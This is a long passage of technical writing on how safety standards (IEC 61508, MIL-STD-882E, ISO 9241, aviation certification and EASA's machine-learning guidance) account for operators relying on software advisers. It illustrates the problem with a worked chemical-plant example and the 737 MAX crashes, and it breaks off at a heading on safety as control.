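Standards committees now put less weight on human error rates. Compared with the 2010 edition, IEC 62508 focuses less on determining these rates and more on how an organisation supports the people doing the work. It advises managers to design equipment that minimises human error instead of relying too heavily on workers to act correctly. That is probably better advice for running a plant, but an engineer whose formula includes the operator still needs a number for operator error.

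### When one error makes another more likely

Suppose a supervisor checks the operator's response, and each of them fails 1 time in 10. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because the supervisor looks at the same screen and knows what the operator concluded.

In their 1983 handbook for the nuclear industry, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out a way to account for dependence between two people's actions. It is part of a method called THERP, and analysts still use it. The analyst judges how closely the two actions depend on each other and picks one of five levels. Each level has a formula that uses the second person's ordinary failure probability, N, to calculate the probability that they fail once the first person has failed.

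| Dependence | Formula | Supervisor fails after operator has failed (N = 0.1) | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

At high dependence, adding a supervisor cuts the failure rate by less than half. The choice of dependence level therefore matters far more than a small improvement in N. The analyst chooses the level by considering factors such as whether the same crew performs both actions, how soon the second action follows the first, and whether new information arrives in between.

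Swain and Guttmann wrote their dependence levels for people who rely on other people or on their own earlier actions, but an analyst could use the same arithmetic with a software adviser as the party being relied on. SPAR-H could also represent such an adviser, since it multiplies error rates by 50 when instruments are missing or misleading, which would raise a basic diagnosis error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2. However, nobody derived these multipliers or dependence levels from people who work with such software, which gives a conclusion and often a fluent reason for it, rather than a reading such as pressure.

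### An adviser joins the plant

The company now installs software that reads the plant's sensors and tells the operator what is wrong and whether to open the vent. The adviser is wrong on 5 per cent of demands. On those occasions operators follow it 60 per cent of the time and the vessel goes unprotected by them. On the other 95 per cent they still fail 4 per cent of the time, because they hesitate, disagree or slip. This is the earlier formula for a team's error rate:

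P(operator fails) = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.030 + 0.038 = 0.068

Operator failure falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent, so accidents fall from 10⁻⁴ to 0.1 × 0.068 × 0.01 = 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A manager might want to use this margin. The trip could now fail 1 time in 68 and the plant would still meet its target, so she could test the valve about every seventeen months instead of every twelve.

Then someone checks the wiring and finds that the adviser uses the same pressure sensor as the trip. Twenty per cent of the trip's failures happen because this sensor reads low. When it does, the trip doesn't fire and the adviser reports that the pressure is normal. Before the company installed the adviser, the operator judged the pressure from other gauges, so the faulty sensor didn't mislead her.

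An accident needs both layers to fail, so what matters is how often the operator fails when the trip has failed:

P(operator fails, given that the trip has failed) = 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.068 = 0.174

The accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.174, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Leaving the sensor's faults out of the 6.8 per cent makes no difference at this precision. The plant misses its target by a wide margin and is more dangerous than it was before it had an adviser.

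| | Operator fails | Trip fails | Operator fails when trip has failed | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Adviser with its own sensor | 6.8% | 1% | 6.8% | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adviser sharing the trip's sensor | 6.8% | 1% | 17.4% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

Testing the layers separately would not reveal the problem, because the adviser would still be wrong 5 per cent of the time, the operators would still fail on 6.8 per cent of demands, and the trip would still fail 1 time in 100. The plant misses its target if the shared sensor causes more than about 6 per cent of the trip's failures.

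Training operators to be more sceptical would help, but they would have to follow wrong advice less than about 29 per cent of the time to bring the plant back within its target. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. Operators are experts and may do much better, but a false report of "pressure normal" is hard to doubt when nothing else looks wrong. Giving the adviser a separate sensor of a different type would be a more reliable fix.

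An engineer who applied the 2010 edition carefully could have caught this, because its independence rule forbids the shared sensor if the adviser counts as part of the operator's layer. But she may well not count it. The drawings show a trip with a sensor, and a person with an alarm and a vent, and they may include the adviser only as office software that sends no commands to the plant. The adviser connects the two layers by influencing what the operator believes, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. IEC is adding requirements to the hardware part of the third edition on common cause failures, in which one cause disables several things at once. These will help here only if engineers examine whatever informs the operator as well as the trip's own channels.

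### What the third edition changes for people

IEC states in a note to the draft's scope that a person can form part of a safety-related system, but that human factors requirements for the design of such systems are "not considered in detail". The 2010 edition has nearly the same note. The draft's introduction does say that a safety strategy "shall also consider the influence of humans", but the drafting rules of ISO and IEC don't allow requirements in an introduction, so an assessor would have little basis for failing a plant that ignored this statement.

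The scope now clarifies human factors, AI and security. IEC's (2026) list of changes for the final draft limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance for the rest. IEC's 2025 draft of the software part contains only the references. For the part with example methods for setting safety integrity levels (SILs), IEC lists only updated references and alignment with the other parts, so there is probably no new way to calculate the operator's share.

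Hazard analysis is a sensible place to begin. If the analyst has to consider people at that stage, she has a reason to ask what the operator at the vessel will be looking at when the cooling fails, and she may discover the shared sensor. For later stages, there is no detailed rule for how the adviser should present its conclusions or for measuring how often operators follow wrong ones. The final draft has more detailed requirements for people's competence, but a fully competent operator could still believe the adviser when it is wrong.

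IEC also adds a definition of human error to the draft's vocabulary, as a discrepancy between the action a person took or omitted and the one intended or required. Suppose the plant's procedure tells the operator to follow the adviser, and doing so leads to an accident. She did what she intended and what the procedure required, so on one reading she made no error and the analyst has nothing to count. IEC 62508 avoids this problem with a broader term, human failure, which covers any deviation from the action needed to achieve the objective, whatever the reason. The broader term is therefore the better one for counting misplaced trust.

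None of this is in force yet, and the 2010 edition applies until the new one is published. IEC lists the new edition as still in development, with voting on the final draft closing on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, an industry group that contributes to the revision, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

### Which AI the standard admits

For AI, the third edition borrows a classification from TR 5469. Indian readers have the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The classification depends on whether engineers know how to show that the software is safe enough:

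- Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards, such as an adviser that works through a fixed set of written rules.
- Class II is AI for which existing standards cover only part of what is necessary, though engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest, such as further verification and validation.
- Class III is AI for which nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

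Each component has its own class, so one product can contain components of different classes. In a neural network, the underlying program libraries may be in class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in class II or III. The same model could move from class III to class II as testing methods improve.

IEC applies the general part of the draft to class I, and to class II only in combination with another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. That part mentions class III only in a note that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware running such software. But the scope of the software part, in the version that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment, names all three classes and puts no condition on class II. The difference matters because it decides whether a maker could use the standard at all for a model that nobody knows how to verify. It looks more like a drafting error than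 a disagreement, since the sentence in the software part is garbled and the two parts give different clause numbers for the same definitions. IEC's public summaries of the final drafts, including its list of changes to the software part, don't show which version the committee kept. Relying on the broader wording would be unwise until the final text is published.

TS 22440 isn't ready either. According to BSI, a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees is writing it. The first part will contain requirements for use alongside functional safety standards, according to DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that the third part, which has worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. So the third edition could appear before the document it relies on for class II is complete.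 Most companies want the new edition because of trained models, and many would have to wait for TS 22440.

Even when both documents exist, an adviser fits them awkwardly. TR 5469 offers methods for AI in protective devices but none for AI that provides information to users, which is all an adviser does. The report also sorts AI by how a system uses it, and the adviser in the plant could go in three places:

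| Usage level | What it covers | Why the adviser might belong there |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | AI in the safety-related system that can't make automated decisions for it | The operator's response is a safety function, and the adviser is part of it |
| C | AI outside the safety function with an indirect effect on it | The adviser only influences a person |
| D | AI with no effect on the safety function because of separation | The adviser runs on its own computer |

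Level D would be a mistake for any adviser that the operator consults in an emergency. At that level, the existing standards' approach to risk reduction is enough whatever the class of the AI, and the model may even keep learning in service. At the other levels, the report assumes that learning stops before the system goes into use. The report's example of sufficient separation is a "sandbox", which prevents one program from interfering with another. A sandbox can isolate the adviser from the trip completely, but the operator still reads the adviser's screen and acts on it. A2 is the right choice here because the plant's calculation takes credit for her response, though the report's wording doesn't require an analyst to choose it.

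### A military standard that grades software by its control

The Pentagon's 2012 standard, MIL-STD-882E, deals with advice more directly. It assigns software a control category based on how much control the software has over a hazard, then combines that category with the severity of the possible accident to produce an index from 1 to 5. The index determines how much work the developer has to do.

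| Control category | What the software does | Index if the accident would be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must immediately take a set action | 1 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
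| Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding an accident doesn't require her to act | 3 |
| No safety impact | Has no part in the hazard | 5 |

At index 1, the developer analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and tests them in depth for safety. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 omits the design analysis as well.

Software that displays information generally ranks below software that directly controls hardware. The exception is a display that requires an immediate, predetermined response from the operator. It falls in the same category as software that controls hardware but leaves time for a safeguard to act, because an operator with no time to think does little more than carry out the display's instruction.

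The lower rank for other information rests on the assumption that bad advice can't cause an accident unless a person accepts it. The protection this gives depends on how often the operator accepts bad advice. If the plant's adviser operated the vent itself, it would leave the vessel unprotected on 5 per cent of demands. With an operator who follows wrong advice 60 per cent of the time, the vessel is left unprotected on 3 per cent, so her judgement reduces these failures by a factor of only 1.7. If she followed wrong advice 80 per cent of the time, the factor would be 1.25. Neither reduction justifies less analysis of the software, and she also makes errors of her own when the advice is right.

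In the military approach, the category for critical decisions requires several independent safeguards. On a fair reading, an analyst who admits that the operator isn't independent of the advisory software would have to put the software in a higher category, where it gets more scrutiny. But the analyst has to admit this early, when the team has no measurements of how operators behave and a lower category would save the project money. A safer rule would be to grade advice as though the software carried it out, until someone has shown that operators reject most of the software's errors.

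CRUSER, which judges the current standard inadequate for such teams, names a successor, MIL-STD-882F, among the documents that its research could improve.

### The case for leaving people to sector standards

IEC's defenders can argue that detailed rules about people don't belong in a general standard. A train driver, a nurse and a plant operator differ in training, workload and the time they have to respond, so one set of rules would be too vague for all of them or wrong for most. IEC (2010) described a major objective of the second edition as helping committees write sector standards that take full account of all the relevant factors. The third edition keeps this objective, and IEC cites IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry, as an example of the result.

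IEC 61511 has rules that affect the operator at the vessel. One lets a plant claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from a protection layer in its ordinary control system. If the alarm and the adviser both run there, the engineers can't claim the improvement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, so the manager can't use it to justify fewer valve tests. The rule is a sensible guard against optimistic claims, but it doesn't account for the shared sensor. The plant would still claim a factor of ten, although the real figure is less than six when the trip has failed.

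The defence also depends on sector committees keeping their own standards up to date. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the current set of IEC 61511 documents, is dated February 2026, but its requirements date from 2016, with an amendment from 2017. They predate the software that companies now want to put in control rooms. A new edition of the general standard doesn't automatically update the sector standards. According to the draft scope that BSI published, the general standard's requirements apply to a sector committee's publications only if that committee refers to or includes them. The new human factors requirements will therefore reach plants through IEC 61511 only when its committee adopts them.

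Companies can apply IEC 61508 directly where no sector standard exists, which IEC names as the standard's second objective. These companies have no sector rules on human factors to follow, and they are also likely to be the ones introducing software into work that has never had a functional safety standard.

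## Human factors standards and the aircraft example

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 refers engineers to other documents for most guidance on people. Much of that guidance comes from human factors, the study and design of work, equipment and organisation around human abilities and limits. Human factors specialists have written standards for interactive systems in general, for medical devices and for nuclear control rooms. Aviation regulators also let engineers count on a pilot's response when judging how dangerous a fault is. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, showed how weak the evidence for such a response can be.

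### Designing around the user

ISO 9241-210 describes human-centred design as a cycle of four activities. Designers find out who will use the system, for what tasks and in what surroundings. They write down what those users need, produce a design, and evaluate it with users or by expert inspection. If they find a problem, they return to whichever activity caused it. The aim is usability, which in the ISO 9241 series means that specified users can reach specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified setting.

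A team that followed this cycle for AI Consult, the adviser in the Nairobi clinics, would probably have found before launch that some officers wrote up their notes too late for an alert to help. ISO also recommends monitoring a system during long-term use, as Penda did when it tracked unresolved alerts.

The cycle is less likely to catch misplaced trust. An officer who stops checking the tool's answers works faster and may like it more, so efficiency improves and satisfaction may too. Her effectiveness, the third measure of usability, may fall, but the evaluators will see this only if the tool gives wrong advice in some of their test cases, and ISO 9241-210 doesn't specifically require such cases. The evaluators won't learn much from users' reports either, since Shaw and Nave's chatbot raised people's confidence even though it was wrong half the time.

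IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, focuses on harm. The manufacturer describes the users and the setting, looks for ways people could use the device wrongly, and writes out the scenarios in which this could hurt someone. It tries early designs on users to find problems, then tests the finished interface on selected scenarios. For AI Consult, one scenario might be that a busy officer closes the red window out of habit. Testing might show that the close button sits where her cursor already is.

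The standard defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. An officer who trusts a green light and prescribes a dangerous drug fits this definition, because she expected the prescription to be safe. But a note excludes malfunctions of the device. A manufacturer could treat the false green light as a malfunction and leave it to the software engineers, who would measure how often the model is wrong but not how officers respond.

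Even if a manufacturer includes the false green in its final test, it will learn little about b, the chance that a user accepts wrong advice. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each user group for that test. A test of that size can reveal a badly placed button, but even if all 15 officers noticed the error, the share of officers who would miss it could still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

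Nuclear regulators consider the widest range of human factors beyond the interface. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, to review applicants' human factors programmes. The first six of its 12 elements cover programme management, operating experience, the division of functions between people and machines, task analysis, staffing, and the human actions that matter most to risk. The next three cover displays and controls, procedures, and training. The last three cover verifying and validating the design, checking that the plant as built matches it, and monitoring people's performance in service.

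In the invented chemical plant, where an adviser tells the operator whether to open a vent, such a review would include a task analysis listing the information the operator needs at each step. From that list, the analyst might well discover that the adviser and the automatic trip share a pressure sensor. Because the plant's risk calculation counts opening the vent as a protection, the reviewers would expect evidence that operators can do it in time. Crews would then work through accidents in a full simulator, and some scenarios could include a sensor that reads low.

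The nuclear method is the best starting point of the three for a human-machine team, but it depends on someone choosing the right scenarios. Testing a crew with a correct adviser doesn't show how the crew would perform with one that is wrong but plausible. The method also relies on a regulator that can refuse a licence and on applicants who can afford a full simulator, and Penda's clinics have neither.

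### The assumption that people use tools

A paper for NATO on robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems argues that the ISO 9241 series assumes the system is a tool. On this assumption, the user has a goal, and designers can judge the system by how well it helps her reach it. The assumption fits an adviser like AI Consult less well, because part of the adviser's purpose is to change what she was going to do. It starts without a request and interrupts when it disagrees with her.

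ISO covered such systems in a technical report, ISO/TR 9241-810 (2020). It deals with systems ranging from robots to software that acts without user input, including the effects on people when several such systems interact. The report identifies the new ergonomic problems and where further standards might help. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements.

Six years later, the requirements are still largely missing. Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, describe the international standards on human factors in relation to safety and AI as limited, and call this an unresolved gap. They also say the usual design cycle is difficult to apply to models that developers retrain on new data. Designers of rule-based software could test it with users, correct it and test it again until it was ready. A retrained model has no such endpoint, because it may behave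 differently from the version users tested.

Vatn and Myklebust recommend that AI specialists, users and experts in the work stay involved throughout the system's life. They point to an existing standard that could help, ANSI/HFES 400, which gives a scale for judging how ready a system is for its users. But the scale only summarises evidence, so someone still has to find out what people do when the system gives wrong advice.

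### How aircraft certification counts the crew

American rules for large aircraft deal with faults and usability in separate sections. Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations covers faults, and requires designers to make those with worse effects rarer. The figures below come from the accompanying guidance. Each level of severity also has a development assurance level, which sets how strictly developers must work, as a safety integrity level does in a chemical plant.

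| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No calculation required | D |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to perform reliably, or a few people badly hurt | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

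Section 25.1302, which the FAA added in 2013, covers equipment that the crew uses. As Neogi and colleagues explain, designers must make controls and displays clear and enable pilots to see the effects of their actions. The equipment's behavior must be "predictable and unambiguous" and let the crew intervene. Designers must also, as far as practicable, enable skilled pilots to manage the errors they can be expected to make.

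A cockpit adviser whose display doesn't show which mode the system is in would not comply with this section. It is less clear whether a trained model can meet the requirement. Neogi and colleagues warn that a learned component may stop meeting its specification when people use it outside the conditions it was trained for, and a pilot may have no way of recognising when it is outside those conditions.

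The functional hazard assessment, an early step in the method of ARP4761A, draws on both subjects. Analysts list what the aircraft and its systems do and how each function could fail. For each failure, they describe how they expect the crew to respond, then judge the effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. A separate human factors team supplies the analysis behind the expected response. The severity of the effect determines how rare the failure has to be and how much work the developers must do.

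Analysts therefore account for the pilots' expected response when they rate a failure's severity, before they assign any probability. If a failure would destroy the aircraft without pilot action, but pilots can easily counter it, the analyst may rate it as major. The guidance on section 25.1309 allows analysts to assume correct action if the crew can take it in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. When these conditions are met, an analyst can assume that the pilot never fails, whereas the chemical plant's engineers assumed that the operator fails 1 time in 10.

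### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When MCAS detected that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, it moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time.

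Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't, and rated this hazard as "major" in normal flight. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column and trim the aircraft to relieve the force. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would carry out from memory an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the motor that moves it.

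They also had to do this quickly. The US House of Representatives' transport committee, which investigated the crashes, reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic.

Boeing had simulator evidence for its rating. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and pilots coped. But according to the NTSB, the engineers did not simulate the faults that could cause this movement, such as a sensor falsely showing a steep angle. That false reading would also set off other warnings, so a real crew would have to deal with alerts that the pilots in Boeing's tests did not face.

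On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, from the moment the aircraft left the runway. Alerts also showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS, which Boeing's crew manuals had not explained, began to push the nose down, and it started again each time the captain stopped correcting it. He countered it more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The aircraft hit the sea, and all 189 people on board died.

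The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely, which is evidence that pilots could recover. But three pilots were in the cockpit, and they needed several minutes to find the solution.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the runaway stabiliser procedure. On 10 March 2019, a false reading again activated MCAS, this time on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots used the procedure's cut-out switches to turn off the motor that moves the stabiliser. By then the aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the wheel for moving the stabiliser by hand hard to turn, and the first officer reported that it wasn't working. The crew turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

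The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. In its final report on Lion Air, Indonesia's transport safety committee listed the assumptions about crew response as a contributing factor but noted that they were consistent with industry guidelines. Boeing could have followed the accepted method and still reached the wrong rating, because the method did not require it to test the assumption under realistic conditions.

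One can reasonably argue that the crews bear more of the responsibility. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the NTSB objected that it neglected the pilots' performance, and maintained that appropriate crew action under the existing procedures would have saved the aircraft. The NTSB may be right, but a hazard assessment has to predict what pilots will do in the cockpit they actually face, and that prediction can be wrong even if they could have done better.

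A short calculation shows how much the rating demanded of them. Suppose that MCAS acted wrongly as often as a major failure may occur, 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, and that a crew which failed to respond would lose the aircraft. To keep such losses within the limit for catastrophic failures, the crew's failure probability p has to satisfy

10⁻⁵ × p ≤ 10⁻⁹, so p ≤ 10⁻⁴

The pilots could therefore fail no more than 1 time in 10,000. Investigators examined three flights, and the crews failed on two of them. Three flights are far too few to establish a rate, but two failures would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were close to 1 in 10,000.

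The fault also resembles the shared sensor problem in the chemical plant. One false reading made MCAS push the nose down and, at the same time, set off many cockpit warnings that made the push harder to recognise.

### Repairing the assumption

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. For existing aircraft, it recommended that manufacturers reconsider any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and include every alert the crew would see. It also recommended that the FAA develop tools for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and write those tools into its rules and guidance. Finally, it recommended that the FAA develop standards for systems that help a crew diagnose a fault when many alerts appear at once.

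The authorities also asked two SAE committees, one for development assurance and one for human factors, to address the problem. According to Neogi and colleagues, manufacturers check crew responses under their own procedures, for example with pilots in simulators. But the industry has no agreed document on how to validate these responses or what justification is enough. SAE subcommittee S-18H is writing reports on how human factors specialists and safety analysts should work together, starting with the functional hazard assessment.

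Progress has been slow. SAE Update (2023) listed the first of these reports, AIR7127, as in development in March 2023, and Neogi and colleagues cite a draft from 2024. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, is writing a counterpart to AIR7127. Its *WG-63 SG-2* page gives a target publication date of 30 June 2026, but in late July the page still listed the document as a draft, with no meetings scheduled. More than seven years after the second crash, the work has not yet produced a requirement, and AIR7127 won't be one, because SAE publishes documents of this type for information.

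FlightGlobal reported that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has proposed its own method, a certification memorandum with structured steps for validating what manufacturers assume about the crew of a large aircraft. It covers how pilots recognise a failure and how they work out what is wrong. IFAirworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* lists both among the elements missing from existing guidance. The proposal addresses the right part of the problem, since the 737 MAX crews had to diagnose the failure before any procedure could help them, but such memoranda are only guidance.

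Simulator trials can expose a badly wrong assumption about pilots, such as the one about MCAS, but they can't justify assuming that a pilot never fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews fail less than 1 time in 10,000, a manufacturer would need crews to handle about 30,000 simulated malfunctions without a single mistake. With 300, it could show only that they fail less than 1 time in 100.

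It is safer to depend less on the pilot, as Boeing's redesign does. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once per event, and its action is always weak enough for the crew to overcome with the control column. This follows Guide 51, which puts design changes first.

New kinds of aircraft will widen the gap. Analysts can often base the expected response to an engine failure on decades of experience, but they have no such record for a pilot who shares control of an electric aircraft with software. Neogi and colleagues expect that more of these inputs will need dedicated studies, and NASA is running such studies in simulators.

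### Levels of authority

EASA has gone further than other aviation regulators in writing down what it expects of a team that includes AI. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, classifies systems by how much authority they have.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the person with information | Decides and acts |
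| 1B, cognitive assistance | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A, cooperation | Can decide and act under the person's direction | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
| 2B, collaboration | As at 2A, but works jointly with the person | As at 2A |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing |

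The concept paper distinguishes cooperation from collaboration. A cooperating machine helps a person reach her own goal, follows a division of tasks that the designers fixed in advance, and reports what it is doing. It doesn't need to share her understanding of the situation. A collaborating machine works with her towards a shared goal. The two have to maintain a shared understanding of the situation and change the plan or the division of tasks as they go, so communication becomes essential.

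When a pilot lands an electric aircraft on a rooftop, a cooperating system might slow the aircraft to a hover at her command and show her each stage. A collaborating system might detect worsening wind, suggest another rooftop, take account of her objection and offer to handle the radio while she flies. The collaborating system might be more useful, but its designers also have to show that the pilot always knows who is doing what.

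Like the Pentagon's control categories, these levels describe authority rather than influence. AI Consult would be at level 1B because the officer decides, no matter how often she accepts its suggestions. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options, and quotes the company as saying that the pilot "remains the decision-maker". This establishes the system's level, but not how often pilots would reject a bad option.

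At level 2, EASA gives some authority to the machine while the person remains accountable for the operation, so authority and responsibility are mismatched by design. EASA promises that she can override the machine "at any time", but even with the controls to do so, she may not notice the need in time. The 737 MAX crews faced this problem with a system that they could in principle switch off.

EASA also limits which functions may contain a trained model. At first, it will accept models trained on labelled examples only at assurance level C or below, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. Designers may sometimes lower the level of one component because another can catch its errors. Until EASA has more experience, it rules this out within the parts that contain the model, which is a sensible precaution when nobody knows whether two components tend to fail together.

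However, the limit depends on the severity rating, which depends on the expected crew response. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS action in normal flight as major, which corresponds to level C. If a manufacturer today proposed a trained model for a similar function, with the same assumption about its pilots, EASA's limit would not exclude it. So validating crew response matters even more for AI than for conventional equipment.

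### From concept paper to rules

EASA proposed its first rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and EASA intends it as the basis of a framework for AI across aviation. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes NPA 2025-07 as the first part of a two-stage proposal.

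Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, still to come, will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. It could also affect how people train to work with AI, because EASA's terms of reference list the regulations on licensing pilots and air traffic controllers among the rules concerned.

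In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds guidance for level 3, where the person may be remote or absent, although the rules for level 2 are not yet final. It also covers further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

### Which teaming objectives can be verified

The second issue of the concept paper sets objectives for the human side of the team as well as for the model. Many require the applicant to design the system "with the ability" to do something. An applicant can show fairly easily that a system has an ability, but it is much harder to show that the ability helps the pilot.

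| Objective, in outline | What a tester can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person to cross-check certain decisions | Whether the request appears every time it should | Whether she checks or just agrees |
| Strengthen the person's awareness of the situation | Her answers to questions during a paused simulation | How many correct answers are enough |
| Support a shared awareness of the situation | Whether her account and the machine's data agree on chosen facts | Which facts matter, and whether both are wrong |
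| Propose a better plan and argue for it | Whether a proposal appears in prepared scenarios | Whether she also accepts bad proposals |
| Detect poor decisions by the person | Missed errors and false alarms in prepared scenarios | Who decides what a poor decision is in new situations |

A tester can verify the first objective in the ordinary way, by feeding in the relevant cases and counting the requests. Objectives about awareness can be measured in a simulator, and researchers have used such measures for decades, but a measurement becomes a requirement only when someone sets a pass mark. The last objective is the hardest, because a system that could detect poor decisions in every situation would need to identify the right decision itself, and it is then unclear why a person should be making the decision.

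EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with an appropriate level of detail and at an appropriate time. Testers can check whether pilots understand an explanation and how long they take to read it. But a clear explanation may still do harm if it makes a wrong answer more convincing. A better test compares how often pilots follow good and bad advice with and without the explanation.

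EASA appears to be moving towards that kind of question. Its slides from November 2025 show that it moved over-reliance from the ethics objectives to human factors, where engineers are more likely to measure it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) accepts that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, which Boeing would have had trouble showing in its assessment of MCAS.

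The same paper suggests that organisations may not need to qualify an AI tool formally if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Whether a check meets that condition depends largely on how regulators interpret "independently", and a reviewer who reads the tool's answer before forming her own is unlikely to count as independent.

Specialists also lack established methods for producing the evidence. Most methods of human factors assurance were not designed for human-AI teams, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. EASA says that the concept paper is not yet definitive guidance and that some of the most demanding objectives have no accepted means of compliance. Until the rules are final, EASA can apply the material in individual certification projects, where the agency and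 the applicant have to agree on how much evidence about the pilot is enough.

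## Finding hazards in shared control

Someone has to decide which situations to test before a company can collect evidence about how a pilot or nurse will respond. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX, for example, left out the alarms that a real sensor fault would set off. Hazard analysis is meant to find such situations in advance. The usual methods look for parts that could fail, but a human-machine team can have an accident even when every part works.

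### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Most of the common methods date from the decades before software ran safety-critical equipment. The *UMich Aero Lecture*, which promotes a newer method, says these methods are 50 to 65 years old. In failure modes and effects analysis, an analyst asks how each part could fail and traces the consequences. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Both methods work well for valves and wiring.

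Methods that look for component failures are less likely to find the hazard behind an accident like the one in Moscow in 2012. A Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which redirect engine power to slow the aircraft, did not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner, but this pushed the aircraft forwards and it hit a highway embankment. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) presents this as an accident in which no component failed. It gives rental cars that brought Washington state's ferries to a standstill as another example. An anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, including cars parked on a moving ferry.

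Leveson and Thomas trace the difficulty to the habit of studying a system's parts separately and combining the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and don't influence each other through feedback, and if analysts can examine their interactions two parts at a time. The first condition failed in the invented chemical plant because the adviser shared a sensor with the automatic trip. The second fails whenever a reliable adviser leads people to check less.

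Defenders of the older methods can point out that an analyst can write "reversers stay locked after a soft landing" into a fault tree, and that functional safety engineers already count a wrong requirement as a systematic failure. But the analyst has to think of the soft landing first, and a list of parts that might break doesn't lead her to it.

### Safety as a problem of control

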